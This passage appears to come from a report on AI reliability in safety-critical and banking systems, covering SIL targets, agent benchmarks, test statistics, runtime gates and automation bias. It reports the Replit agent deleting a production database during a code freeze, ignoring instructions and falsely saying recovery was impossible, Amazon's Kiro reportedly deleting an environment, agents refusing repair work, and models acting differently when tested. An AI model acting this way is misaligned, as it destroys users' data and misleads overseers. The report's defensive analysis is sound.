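| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million hours | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million hours | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Engineers choose the level by comparing the risk without protection to the risk society tolerates. The valve on the pressure vessel has to reduce the risk by a factor of 150, so it may fail at most once in 150 demands, which puts it in SIL 2.

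The control system affects safety even when the valve is perfectly independent of it. If the pressure reached the limit once every ten years, the vessel would burst about once in 1,500 years. If a language model adjusted the pump and its settings pushed the pressure to the limit every year, the vessel would burst about once in 150 years, even though the valve was as reliable as before. HSE therefore expects designers to account for ordinary control failures that place extra demands on the protection.

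### Why a benchmark score cannot support these targets

A model that is 99% accurate fails once in 100 cases, which would only just put it at the top of SIL 1 if every failure were dangerous. SIL 1 is harder to meet in continuous control, where it allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A system that makes one decision a minute makes six million decisions in that time.

An average score also hides the failures that matter most, where a model gets the same case wrong every time. In a plant, that case could be a rare emergency. Hardware often wears out at random, so a spare part usually still works when the first one breaks, but an identical copy of a program will fail on the same input as the original. Language models vary more than ordinary software, but they can also fail consistently, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on some of the spacecraft scenarios.

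*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains what a convincing test requires. The test cases must occur in the same proportions as real demands, the system must start each test in the same state, and the tested configuration must be identical to the one in use. Benchmarks rarely meet the first condition, because their designers usually choose tasks for variety or difficulty. If a supplier can update a model without notice, the model in use may differ from the one tested. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with 99% confidence would also require about 46,000 tests without a failure.

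Unless the operator has a robust justification, ONR's inspectors should accept no claim better than about three failures in ten demands for a computer-based system. The best claim that ONR considers justifiable for any single computer-based safety system is one failure in 10,000 demands. To justify a failure rate lower than three in ten, the operator has to test the system and also show that the developers followed excellent practices and that independent experts checked the result. For the most important systems, this includes a rigorous analysis of the source code. Such an analysis would reveal little about a language model, because its behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training.

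Adding more models would not solve this problem. ONR warns inspectors about operators who combine small reliability claims for several low-integrity systems, because the same software fault may affect them all. It limits the combined claim to about one failure in ten. The same precaution is sensible for models, which often make the same mistakes.

Reactor protection at the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to meet a much stricter target, a failure probability of one in 10 million. To reach it, the operator typically claimed one in 1,000 for the primary system and one in 10,000 for the secondary system, then multiplied them. Multiplying them is valid only if the systems don't tend to fail on the same demands, and the argument relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can demonstrate such independence for two complex computer systems.

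A person in the control room adds less protection than many people might expect. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one in every ten times it is needed, even in a well-designed system. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in 100. An operator who has to catch a model's dangerous recommendation may fail more often if the recommendation is persuasive.

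### What a model can do outside the protective function

These targets would be unreasonable for a tool that finds a page in a manual. Suppose a pump in a waterworks starts to vibrate. The plant exports the sensor readings to its business network, where a predictive model flags the pump. A language model can retrieve the pump's manual, compare the readings with past repairs and draft a work order. An engineer checks the vibration with another instrument, corrects the draft and decides when to stop the pump. If the model retrieves the wrong pump's manual, the plant may lose a few hours, but the protective system still works.

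False alarms can make even this arrangement unhelpful. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 pumps will fail next month. A predictive model that catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the healthy pumps gives about 59 warnings, 50 of them false. For this reason, CISA advises operators to compare false positives with the rate of real faults. A language model that writes a convincing work order for each false alarm could make the problem worse.

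A model can also help before a plant is running. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% to faulty specifications and another 20% to changes made after the system entered service. A model could search a draft specification for missing cases, such as a valve with no defined behaviour during a power cut. Engineers would still have to review the whole document, since the model may miss some omissions.

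A model can be part of the protective function even if it isn't connected to the equipment. IEC includes decision-support tools in the scope of IEC 61508 if their errors affect safety. HSE treats an alarm system and its operator as safety-related if the plant relies on them to fail less than once in ten demands. A chatbot that tells an operator which valve to close in an emergency could therefore fall under the standard. So could a model that hides low-priority alarms, if one of them is the warning the operator needs.

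### Agents that repair online services

When an online service fails, engineers look for the cause in logs and measurements and repair the fault. Researchers have built several tests of whether agents can do the same. Some give the agent a fixed set of records, some simulate the tools, and others let the agent repair a live system with one fault at a time. *SRE-Marathon* runs a live system continuously with overlapping faults, including defects introduced through the software build process.

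Early results in diagnosing failures were poor. The OpenRCA test contains 335 real failures with 68 gigabytes of records. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 11% of the failures, even with an agent designed for the task.

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) set agents a more practical task. They ran real open-source applications on temporary clusters, introduced faults, and kept traffic flowing while the agents worked. The best model configuration passed 64.3% of the time. The tests are too different for the gap between 11% and 64.3% to measure progress. *Incident-Arena* has only 20 tasks, each worth five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

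The agents' failures included wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and unsafe regressions, in which a change damages something that had worked. An engineer can discard a wrong diagnosis if the agent only gives advice, but an agent with permission to make changes could act on it and turn a slow website into one that doesn't load at all. Fu and colleagues also mark some results as affected by refusals on cybersecurity grounds. In a real outage, an agent that refuses would have to hand the problem to an engineer quickly.

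*SREGym* (2026) grades diagnosis and repair separately. An agent gets full credit only if it identifies the true cause and fixes the failure in the same run, so it can't pass by restarting a service to clear the symptoms temporarily. The test used agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4, with and without short, unrelated disturbances. Sonnet 4.6 also judged the diagnoses, including those from agents that ran on it, so the diagnosis results need an independent check.

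### The Replit agent and the deleted database

On 18 July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, posted that an AI agent from Replit had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. He had been testing Replit's platform, which lets users build software by giving an agent instructions. SFist (2025) describes his screenshots, in which the agent wrote that it had ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

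The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the system back to an earlier state. That was wrong, and he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). NDTV reports that he also alleged the agent had hidden bugs by creating fake data and reports.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which holds an application's live data, and wrote that this "should never be possible". The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause.

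The deletion was possible only because the model disobeyed an instruction and the platform allowed a development agent to delete production data. The freeze existed only as text, so it didn't restrict what the agent could do. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation protects live data even if the model disobeys again, but it wouldn't stop the agent from giving false advice about recovery, which could lead a less persistent user to abandon data that still exists.

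### Amazon's disputed outage

A similar question about blame arose in early 2026, when the Financial Times reported on an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it then chose to "delete and recreate the environment", as quoted by The Decoder from the report.

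Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and rejected the claim that AI was the cause. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. The Stack quotes Amazon as saying that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Gizmodo reports that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people.

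These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because Amazon's statement doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. If the anonymous sources are right, the agent made a bad choice and the engineer's permissions allowed it to take effect. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary tool with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. The agent's choice still matters, because a company also needs to know how often an agent with those permissions would delete something. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, which applies to people as well as agents.

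The Financial Times reported a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, and later told GeekWire that the incident had taken place elsewhere in the company. The published accounts don't make clear what happened.

### What the authorities recommend

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can invent information and may not be reliable enough. For other uses, they want operators to consider first whether an established technology would be adequate.

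If an operator does choose AI, CISA prefers a design in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent route back in. In the waterworks, the model could then read the pump's vibration history, but an attacker who took control of the model couldn't use that connection to reach the pump. Operators should also log the AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator might not know whether an engineer or the AI system changed a setting.

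The guidance is more cautious about systems that control equipment directly. CISA recommends limiting such control unless a person is involved, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also asks operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. For a pump, the threshold might be a recommended speed outside the range that engineers have tested. Operators should try the system on test equipment, then with real hardware in realistic conditions, before connecting it to the plant.

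Some equipment now comes with AI built in, and it may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises buyers to require suppliers to disclose these features and let the operator turn them off. Even a waterworks that has not chosen to use AI may need to ask whether its new controllers contain it.

CISA acknowledges that manual fallback is vulnerable because staff may lose the skills they need to run equipment without AI. If nobody has operated the pumps by hand for two years, staff may be unable to carry out the plant's written fallback. Regular practice would reveal this, but it would use some of the labour that the AI was supposed to save.

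CISA's guidance is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. It notes that international AI standards mostly fit ordinary IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. Nuclear operators in Britain have less freedom because they work under licence conditions. ONR expects them to justify using a computer in a safety system at all. It also expects that when the most important safety functions need different kinds of protection systems and one of those systems is computer-based, another should work without a computer. The current edition of ONR's guide would allow an operator to claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 if software engineering improves, but the operator would first have to justify the claim. ONR scheduled the guide's next major review for December 2026.

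## How much testing shows that a system is reliable enough?

Two versions of the bank's transfer system might each handle 900 of 1,000 past disputes correctly. The first gets every dispute wrong when the account is less than 30 days old, as it is in a tenth of the cases, and gets the rest right. The second fails at random in one case out of ten. The bank can use the first version straight away if it sends disputes over new accounts to employees. It can't do the same with the second, because nobody can tell in advance which cases will fail.

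Suppose two versions of a system both average 90% accuracy, but one always fails the same 10% of cases and the other has an independent 10% chance of failing each time it runs a case. Running every case eight times would separate them. The first version would get 90% of the cases right all eight times, but the second would do so in only about 43% (0.9⁸). Average accuracy also counts a misspelt name and a missing $1,800 credit as one failure each.

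### Four measures besides accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It defines 12 measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

Consistency is whether the system gets the same outcome each time it repeats a task. If *p* is the share of successful runs, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure is designed to exclude accuracy. If a system always fails on the same disputes, those failures are easy to plan for.

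To measure robustness, the researchers divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones, and cap the result at 1. If the bank's system gets 80% of disputes right but only 72% after testers rephrase what the customers said, it scores 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.9.

Predictability is how well the system's stated confidence helps people tell good results from bad ones. The score is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A system that gets seven of ten disputes right scores 0.79 if it states 70% confidence every time, even though this doesn't help an employee find the three to check. It scores 0.97 if it states 95% for the seven successes and 30% for the three failures.

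Bounded severity means that failures do limited harm. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. If 2% of disputes involve a medium violation, the score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.99.

The researchers average the first three dimensions into an overall score and treat severity as a separate condition that an agent has to meet. This is sensible, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score 0.99 on severity, and averaging that score with the others would make the catastrophe even harder to see. But even on its own, the severity score can hide a catastrophe, since an agent that makes minor slips in 4% of cases would also score 0.99. A bank would learn more from a count of violations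 at each severity level.

The list may also be too short for a system that moves money. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. For the bank, these might cover how quickly it can reverse a wrong credit and whether an employee can stop the system.

### Small gains, depending on the yardstick

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They also attempted 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which earlier work had found errors. Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers rephrased the instructions,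 changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They asked each model for its confidence after it finished, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had broken any rules.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled failed tools well, but some lost accuracy when only the wording of a request changed. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

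Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give the scores of two OpenAI models on the airline tasks.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Bounded severity (separate) | 0.97 | 0.96 |

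GPT-5.5 improved accuracy and overall reliability at nearly the same rate, removing about 48% of the remaining failures and about 42% of the remaining unreliability. Accuracy rose by 19 points and reliability by only 0.08 because reliability started much closer to its maximum. Progress was slower on repeated runs, where the gap shrank by only a sixth. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, which might be a fairer comparison.

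In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't believe that forecast, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. But by that reasoning, the two gains in the table are also about equal.

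Reliability also depends on the kind of task. Princeton University's *Agent*, a page on GPT-5.5, gives the model an average consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on the more open-ended GAIA tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, but that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. The half-hour figure describes models from 2025 and is probably out of date.

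Later results on a different kind of work partly support the view that accuracy and reliability improve together. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents, based on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on 39 tasks that involved reproducing the results of scientific papers. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, though five agents are a small sample. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but stated an average confidence of 32%, and no agent's stated confidence separated its successes from its failures better than chance. On the airline tasks in the earlier study, by contrast, most agents were badly overconfident. A bank should therefore test stated confidence on its own cases before using it to decide which disputes skip human review.

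The measures have also had problems. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the first version of the consistency formula gave a score of 0 to any task without a unanimous outcome, so four successes in five runs counted the same as three. Outside readers spotted the mistake. The corrected formula is still rough with only five runs. An agent that succeeds by chance half the time would average 0.2, not 0. Some agents could also find the GAIA answers, either in a folder they had access to or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The researchers fixed this too, but a bank could easily make the same mistake by leaving the employee's final decision in the case file it gives the system.

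Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures and weights is partly subjective, and that they tested only one agent program per benchmark. They argue that a perfect model would need no separate reliability tests, but that current models are not close to perfect on realistic tasks. For high-stakes autonomous work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering.

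### How many clean cases a claim needs

In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't use this definition because nobody has settled what counts as a failure for a general-purpose agent, what requests it will receive or what conditions it will work in. The bank can settle all three for disputed transfers by defining a failure as a wrong deadline, a wrong credit or a missing notice, taking the mix of requests from its own calls, and freezing the version it tests.

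Suppose a system passes all *n* test cases. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of this result is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, provided the cases are independent and representative of live use. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *f* at which that chance falls to 5%, or about 3/*n*. Passing 100 cases therefore supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 3%, and a claim that it is below one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 cases. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*, so a nuclear operator would need about 46,000 tests without a failure to claim a rate below one in 10,000.

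Small benchmarks can't support such claims even with perfect scores. One agent in Nadgir and colleagues' study got all 39 tasks right, but the 95% interval for its accuracy went down to 91.0%. Their method is slightly more cautious than 3/*n*, which would give a lower bound of 92.3%.

Completing the test without a failure is also hard. A system that fails on average once in 2,000 cases is twice as good as the bank requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without one. If the bank allows one failure, it needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim. It has to choose the number of cases before testing starts, because testers who keep adding cases until the result looks good will approve some systems that should fail. If engineers repair the system after a failure, the count has to start again with new cases, because they are now testing a different system.

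To show 99.999% accuracy, the top of the range above, the bank would need 300,000 cases without an error. At 100 disputes a day, that would take more than eight years, and the model would have changed many times by then, so testing alone can't support the claim. For the worst outcomes, such as paying the same credit twice, the bank has to rely on code that prevents them.

### Related cases and unfamiliar ones

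The 3/*n* rule fails if the cases resemble each other too closely. A tester might write 300 disputes and have a model rephrase each in ten ways to get 3,000 cases. If the system treats all ten versions of a dispute alike, the test contains only 300 independent cases, and the upper bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. The health care benchmark with 300 tasks built from ten templates has the same weakness.

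Real cases usually fall in between. A common approximation divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of related cases in each group and *r* is how strongly their outcomes are correlated, from 0 to 1. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 cases count as about 545 independent cases, and the upper bound is about 0.55%. Repeated runs of one dispute are also related cases. They measure consistency, but the bank can't count them towards the 3,000.

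A more basic problem arises when test cases differ from live use, because a test doesn't measure failures in the kinds of cases it leaves out. Suppose 2% of live disputes come from callers who report several transfers at once, and the test set has none. If the system gets half of these wrong, it fails in at least 1% of all disputes, even if it passed all 3,000 test cases. To claim fewer than one failure in 1,000, the bank must either test every kind of case that makes up more than a tiny share of its calls or send the untested kinds to employees and exclude them from the claim.

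Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this and the exploiting of loopholes in tests have become more common, which makes safety testing before release harder. Their main concern is dangerous abilities that go unnoticed, not wrong deadlines. Still, a customer named "Test User 14" making a round $1,000 transfer is obviously part of a test, and realistic names and amounts take the bank little effort.

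### When the judge makes mistakes

Checking 3,000 full conversations by hand is slow, so testers often have a model judge them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) advises testers to report how well the judge agrees with human labels. A single agreement figure isn't enough to correct the result for the judge's errors, because the judge may recognise good and bad conversations at different rates.

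Suppose a judge recognises 85.2% of true passes and 89.3% of true failures. It then wrongly passes 10.7% of the failures. If the true pass rate is *t*, the judge will report a pass rate of

0.852*t* + 0.107(1 − *t*).

If the judge accepts 20% of runs, the true pass rate is *t* = (0.20 − 0.107) / (0.852 − 0.107), or about 12%. Among 1,000 runs, about 125 would really pass. The judge would accept 106 of these and 94 of the 875 failures, for a total of 200.

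The two rates come from the development data for the CXBench judge and only illustrate the method. They are also imprecise, because the human expert passed only 27 of those runs and failed 93. The 95% interval for the share of true failures that the judge catches runs from about 81% to 94%. Varying that share alone moves the corrected pass rate from about 2% to 18%. Before applying any correction, the bank should therefore have people label several hundred new runs, chosen at random from the system it is testing.

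A correction is least useful when the system rarely fails. In 3,000 runs with no real failures, this judge would still reject about 444. Even if bank employees examined every rejected run and found no real failures, the bank would still have to allow for the failures the judge misses, which raises the number of runs it needs from 3,000 to about 3,360.

### A test programme for the disputed transfer

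*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to describe and test a bank's agents. The paper is a working draft, and its lead author is a former acting head of the OCC. Under the proposal, each test plan would cover normal work, cases at the edge of the agent's task, attempts to provoke forbidden actions, and failures of tools and data. A programme like this for the disputed transfer might look as follows.

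| Test | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Compare the extracted dates with labelled transcripts | Which part fails, and how often | Whether the parts work together |
| Whole workflow | Run a case from call to credit in a copy of the bank's systems | Whether the result and the procedure are both right | How real customers will respond |
| Repeated runs | Run 200 disputes eight times each | Whether the outcome varies by chance | How the system handles other disputes |
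| Rare and severe cases | The caller is not the account holder | Whether the system handles known dangers | How often it fails in ordinary use |
| Altered wording | "I never sent that" replaces "unauthorised transfer" | Whether phrasing changes the outcome | The effect of phrasing that nobody tried |
| Failed tools | The ledger posts the credit but its reply is lost | Whether the system avoids a second payment | How it handles faults nobody introduced |
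| Conflicting documents | The search returns last year's policy beside the current one | Whether the system applies the right version | Whether the policy library is complete |
| Subgroups | Compare new accounts, or callers with different accents | Gaps that the average hides | Small differences, if a group has few cases |
| Live trial without power to act | The system processes today's calls while employees decide them | How it does on the real mix of cases | What its own actions would cause |

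Like the fault experiments described earlier, the tests for failed tools cover only the faults somebody chose. Testers can cover more faults by adding some from the bank's own incident records.

Most of these tests consist of cases chosen for their difficulty. They find faults well, but they can't be used to estimate the failure rate in real calls, where difficult cases are far less common. For this reason, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends reporting stress tests separately from ordinary results. The 3/*n* calculation requires a random sample of real disputes.

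Even a large random sample has few cases from small groups. If 1% of disputes involve new accounts, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. If the system handles all 30 correctly, the bank can only rule out a failure rate above about 10% for new accounts. To claim a rate below 1%, it needs about 300 new-account disputes without a failure. It can collect these separately and report the results apart from the main sample.

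Hsu and colleagues want the institution to set minimum results before the runs and to judge each measure separately, without combining them into one score. An agent that misses a safety minimum doesn't get approval, however good its average. For the transfer system, the bank might require that no unconfirmed caller obtains a credit in the severe cases, and that fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary disputes gets a wrong deadline. Hsu and colleagues also want a record of which conditions the tests covered and how closely the test setting matched live use. The bank would record, for example, that its tests included no calls reporting several transfers.

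The live trial comes last because it uses customers' real calls. The system would extract the facts, calculate the deadlines and draft the letters, but an employee would handle each case as usual without seeing the drafts. The bank would then compare the system's work with the employee's. At 100 disputes a day, the bank would collect 3,000 in a month, as long as the supplier didn't change the model during that time.

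Employees make mistakes too, so a disagreement between an employee and the system doesn't prove that the system was wrong. A second employee should settle each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the system. The bank should also check a random sample of the cases where the first employee and the system agreed, because both can overlook the customer's first call and take the date from the second.

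Because the system never speaks to a customer during the trial, the trial can't show whether customers understand the system's questions, read the draft before they approve it, or send the written confirmation after the system gives them the address. It also can't show how carefully employees will check the system's work once they are used to it being right.

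## Which limits and human checks work while the system runs?

A system that passes 3,000 test cases can still get one live case in 1,000 wrong, and its tests can't show how carefully employees will check its work. The bank therefore needs limits that keep mistakes small, and people or software to look for them before they reach a customer. Limits written in code work well when a program can tell exactly whether an action breaks them. Many other errors are left for human reviewers, who missed a lot of them in recent experiments.

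### Keeping a mistake small

*Agentao* (Jin, 2026) lists over-privileged actions among the risks of agents and separates the actions a model proposes from those the surrounding program carries out. With this separation, the bank can give each step only the access it needs. The table shows some limits for the transfer system and errors they would miss.

| Limit | In the transfer system | An error it would miss |
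|---|---|---|
| Least necessary permission | Fact extraction can open only the disputed account | The model misreads that account |
| Separate read and write access | Only the posting program can change the ledger | The posting program receives a wrong amount |
| Cap on amount | No automatic credit above $2,000 | Many wrong credits of $1,900 |
| Cap on rate | At most 20 automatic credits an hour | A few wrong credits every day |
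| Draft before submission | The customer confirms the dispute before the program files it | She approves it without reading |
| Extra approval for irreversible actions | A second employee approves any payment to another bank | Both employees rely on the same wrong summary |
| Protection against duplicates | The ledger accepts one credit per case number | Two cases opened for the same transfer |

With these caps, the system can't credit more than $40,000 an hour, whatever goes wrong. That could still add up to $320,000 over an eight-hour day, so the bank also needs a daily cap.

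A cap can also cause harm. After a data theft, hundreds of customers might report genuine fraud on the same day, and the bank could owe many of them a credit by the same deadline. The system should send cases above the cap to employees immediately instead of holding them in a queue.

CXBench's comparison couldn't show whether preventing the agent from submitting its work reduces errors. A better argument for letting the agent prepare only drafts is that a draft is easy to correct, whereas a payment to another bank may be impossible to recover.

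### Enforcing rules outside the model

A limit that exists only in the prompt fails if the model doesn't follow it, as when the Replit agent ignored its code freeze. A more dependable design uses a separate program to check each tool call before it runs.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a transfer and the recipient is not a verified family member, the program asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the action, run a prepared alternative or have the model reconsider. Evaluating the conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, while a typical run of the coding agent tested took 25 seconds.

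In tests with a robot agent, the rules eliminated hazardous actions in all ten categories. The agent's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For coding agents, the rules caught more than 90% of unsafe programs. The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks being tested.

When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code. Some rules protected only the files named in the examples and missed similar ones. Another banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from even watering a houseplant.

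In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) later tested AgentSpec on customer-service and computer tasks. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, 7 to 37 violations remained, and two combinations had more violations with AgentSpec than with no guard. The researchers were also testing their own competing system, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

In one system, the model writes a plan in a formal language before it calls any tool. A verifier checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. If the check fails, the model can revise the plan up to eight times. A monitor then checks each call during the run, and if it blocks one, the agent can use the plan to find another path.

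Soteria had no violations in 207 tasks with any of four models. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. It cost about $0.80 per airline task, against $0.32 with no guard.

The result of zero violations is weaker evidence than it seems, because He and colleagues counted violations using the same formal rules that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based guard, recommends mutation tests, in which testers put small mistakes into the rules to see whether the test cases expose them.

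### What a gate cannot enforce

A gate is a program that allows or blocks each action before it happens. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules a gate can guarantee. A gate can enforce a daily cap on payments to each recipient, because the record so far shows whether the next payment would exceed the cap. It can also stop an agent from sending anything after the user revokes the agent's access.

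A gate can't enforce a rule that every payment is eventually confirmed. The agent hasn't yet broken the rule when the payment goes out, and blocking it would also block payments that would have been confirmed later. For the same reason, the transfer system needs a timer as well as gates to meet its deadlines.

Soteria can handle some duties of this kind by checking the plan in advance. One of its rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. The verifier confirms that every path to completion includes this step, and the program checks for unfinished duties at the end. If the agent crashes after writing the file but before reading it back, somebody still has to read it back.

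A rule against emailing personal data to strangers is also hard to enforce because it depends on judging whether the text contains personal data, and that judgement can be wrong. A stricter gate misses fewer violations but blocks more legitimate emails, and Ray points out that a gate can meet any safety target by blocking everything. Blocking also changes what the agent tries next, so a gate's results on old records may not predict how it will work in use. The bank should test the agent with the gate switched on.

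Better design can reduce how much a model has to judge. In *ActGov* (2026), the model only labels facts, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an untrusted email, and code applies the policy to those labels. The agent's tools also affect how precisely a gate can enforce a rule. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading copies of a confidential file. A gate can track copies precisely if the agent has separate functions for copying and writing files, but it can only approximate the rule if the agent uses a general command line. The bank should therefore give its agent a function that drafts a dispute, not direct access to the database.

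*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four simple gates on airline customer-service tasks. Without the gates, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures were silent because the airline's tools carried out forbidden changes without an error. With the gates, its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test, and the lower end of the interval for the gain was close to zero.

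The gate for cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but the gate for baggage was right only 2 times out of 42. An institution should therefore check a sample of what each gate blocks. If a gate crashed, the test system let the action through to avoid blocking legitimate actions. For payments, the system should instead block the action and alert an employee.

A blocked agent may not find another way to finish the task. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of runs, but agents often failed to find an acceptable alternative in the turns they had left. *Sapien* (2026) addresses this by telling the agent which value failed which check. For the disputed transfer, the program should pass the case to an employee after a second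 refusal.

### What professionals do with wrong advice

Passing a case to a person helps only if that person notices what is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, can keep them from noticing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of commission, people follow wrong advice, for example by approving a credit for the wrong amount. In an error of omission, they miss something the system didn't flag, such as an earlier call from the customer.

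*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

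The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations given to half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors given flawed advice had the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about twice as large. But every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

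Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw a retrieval system's answers and sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

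In some cases the doctor's first answer was right and the system's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 such cases when they thought none of the citations supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the cases with convincing citations may also have been harder. Still, the result suggests that citations to superseded policies could mislead people at the bank.

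Experience helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but not enough to make them a reliable check. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions for the first ten images were all right, which gave the readers a reason to trust them.

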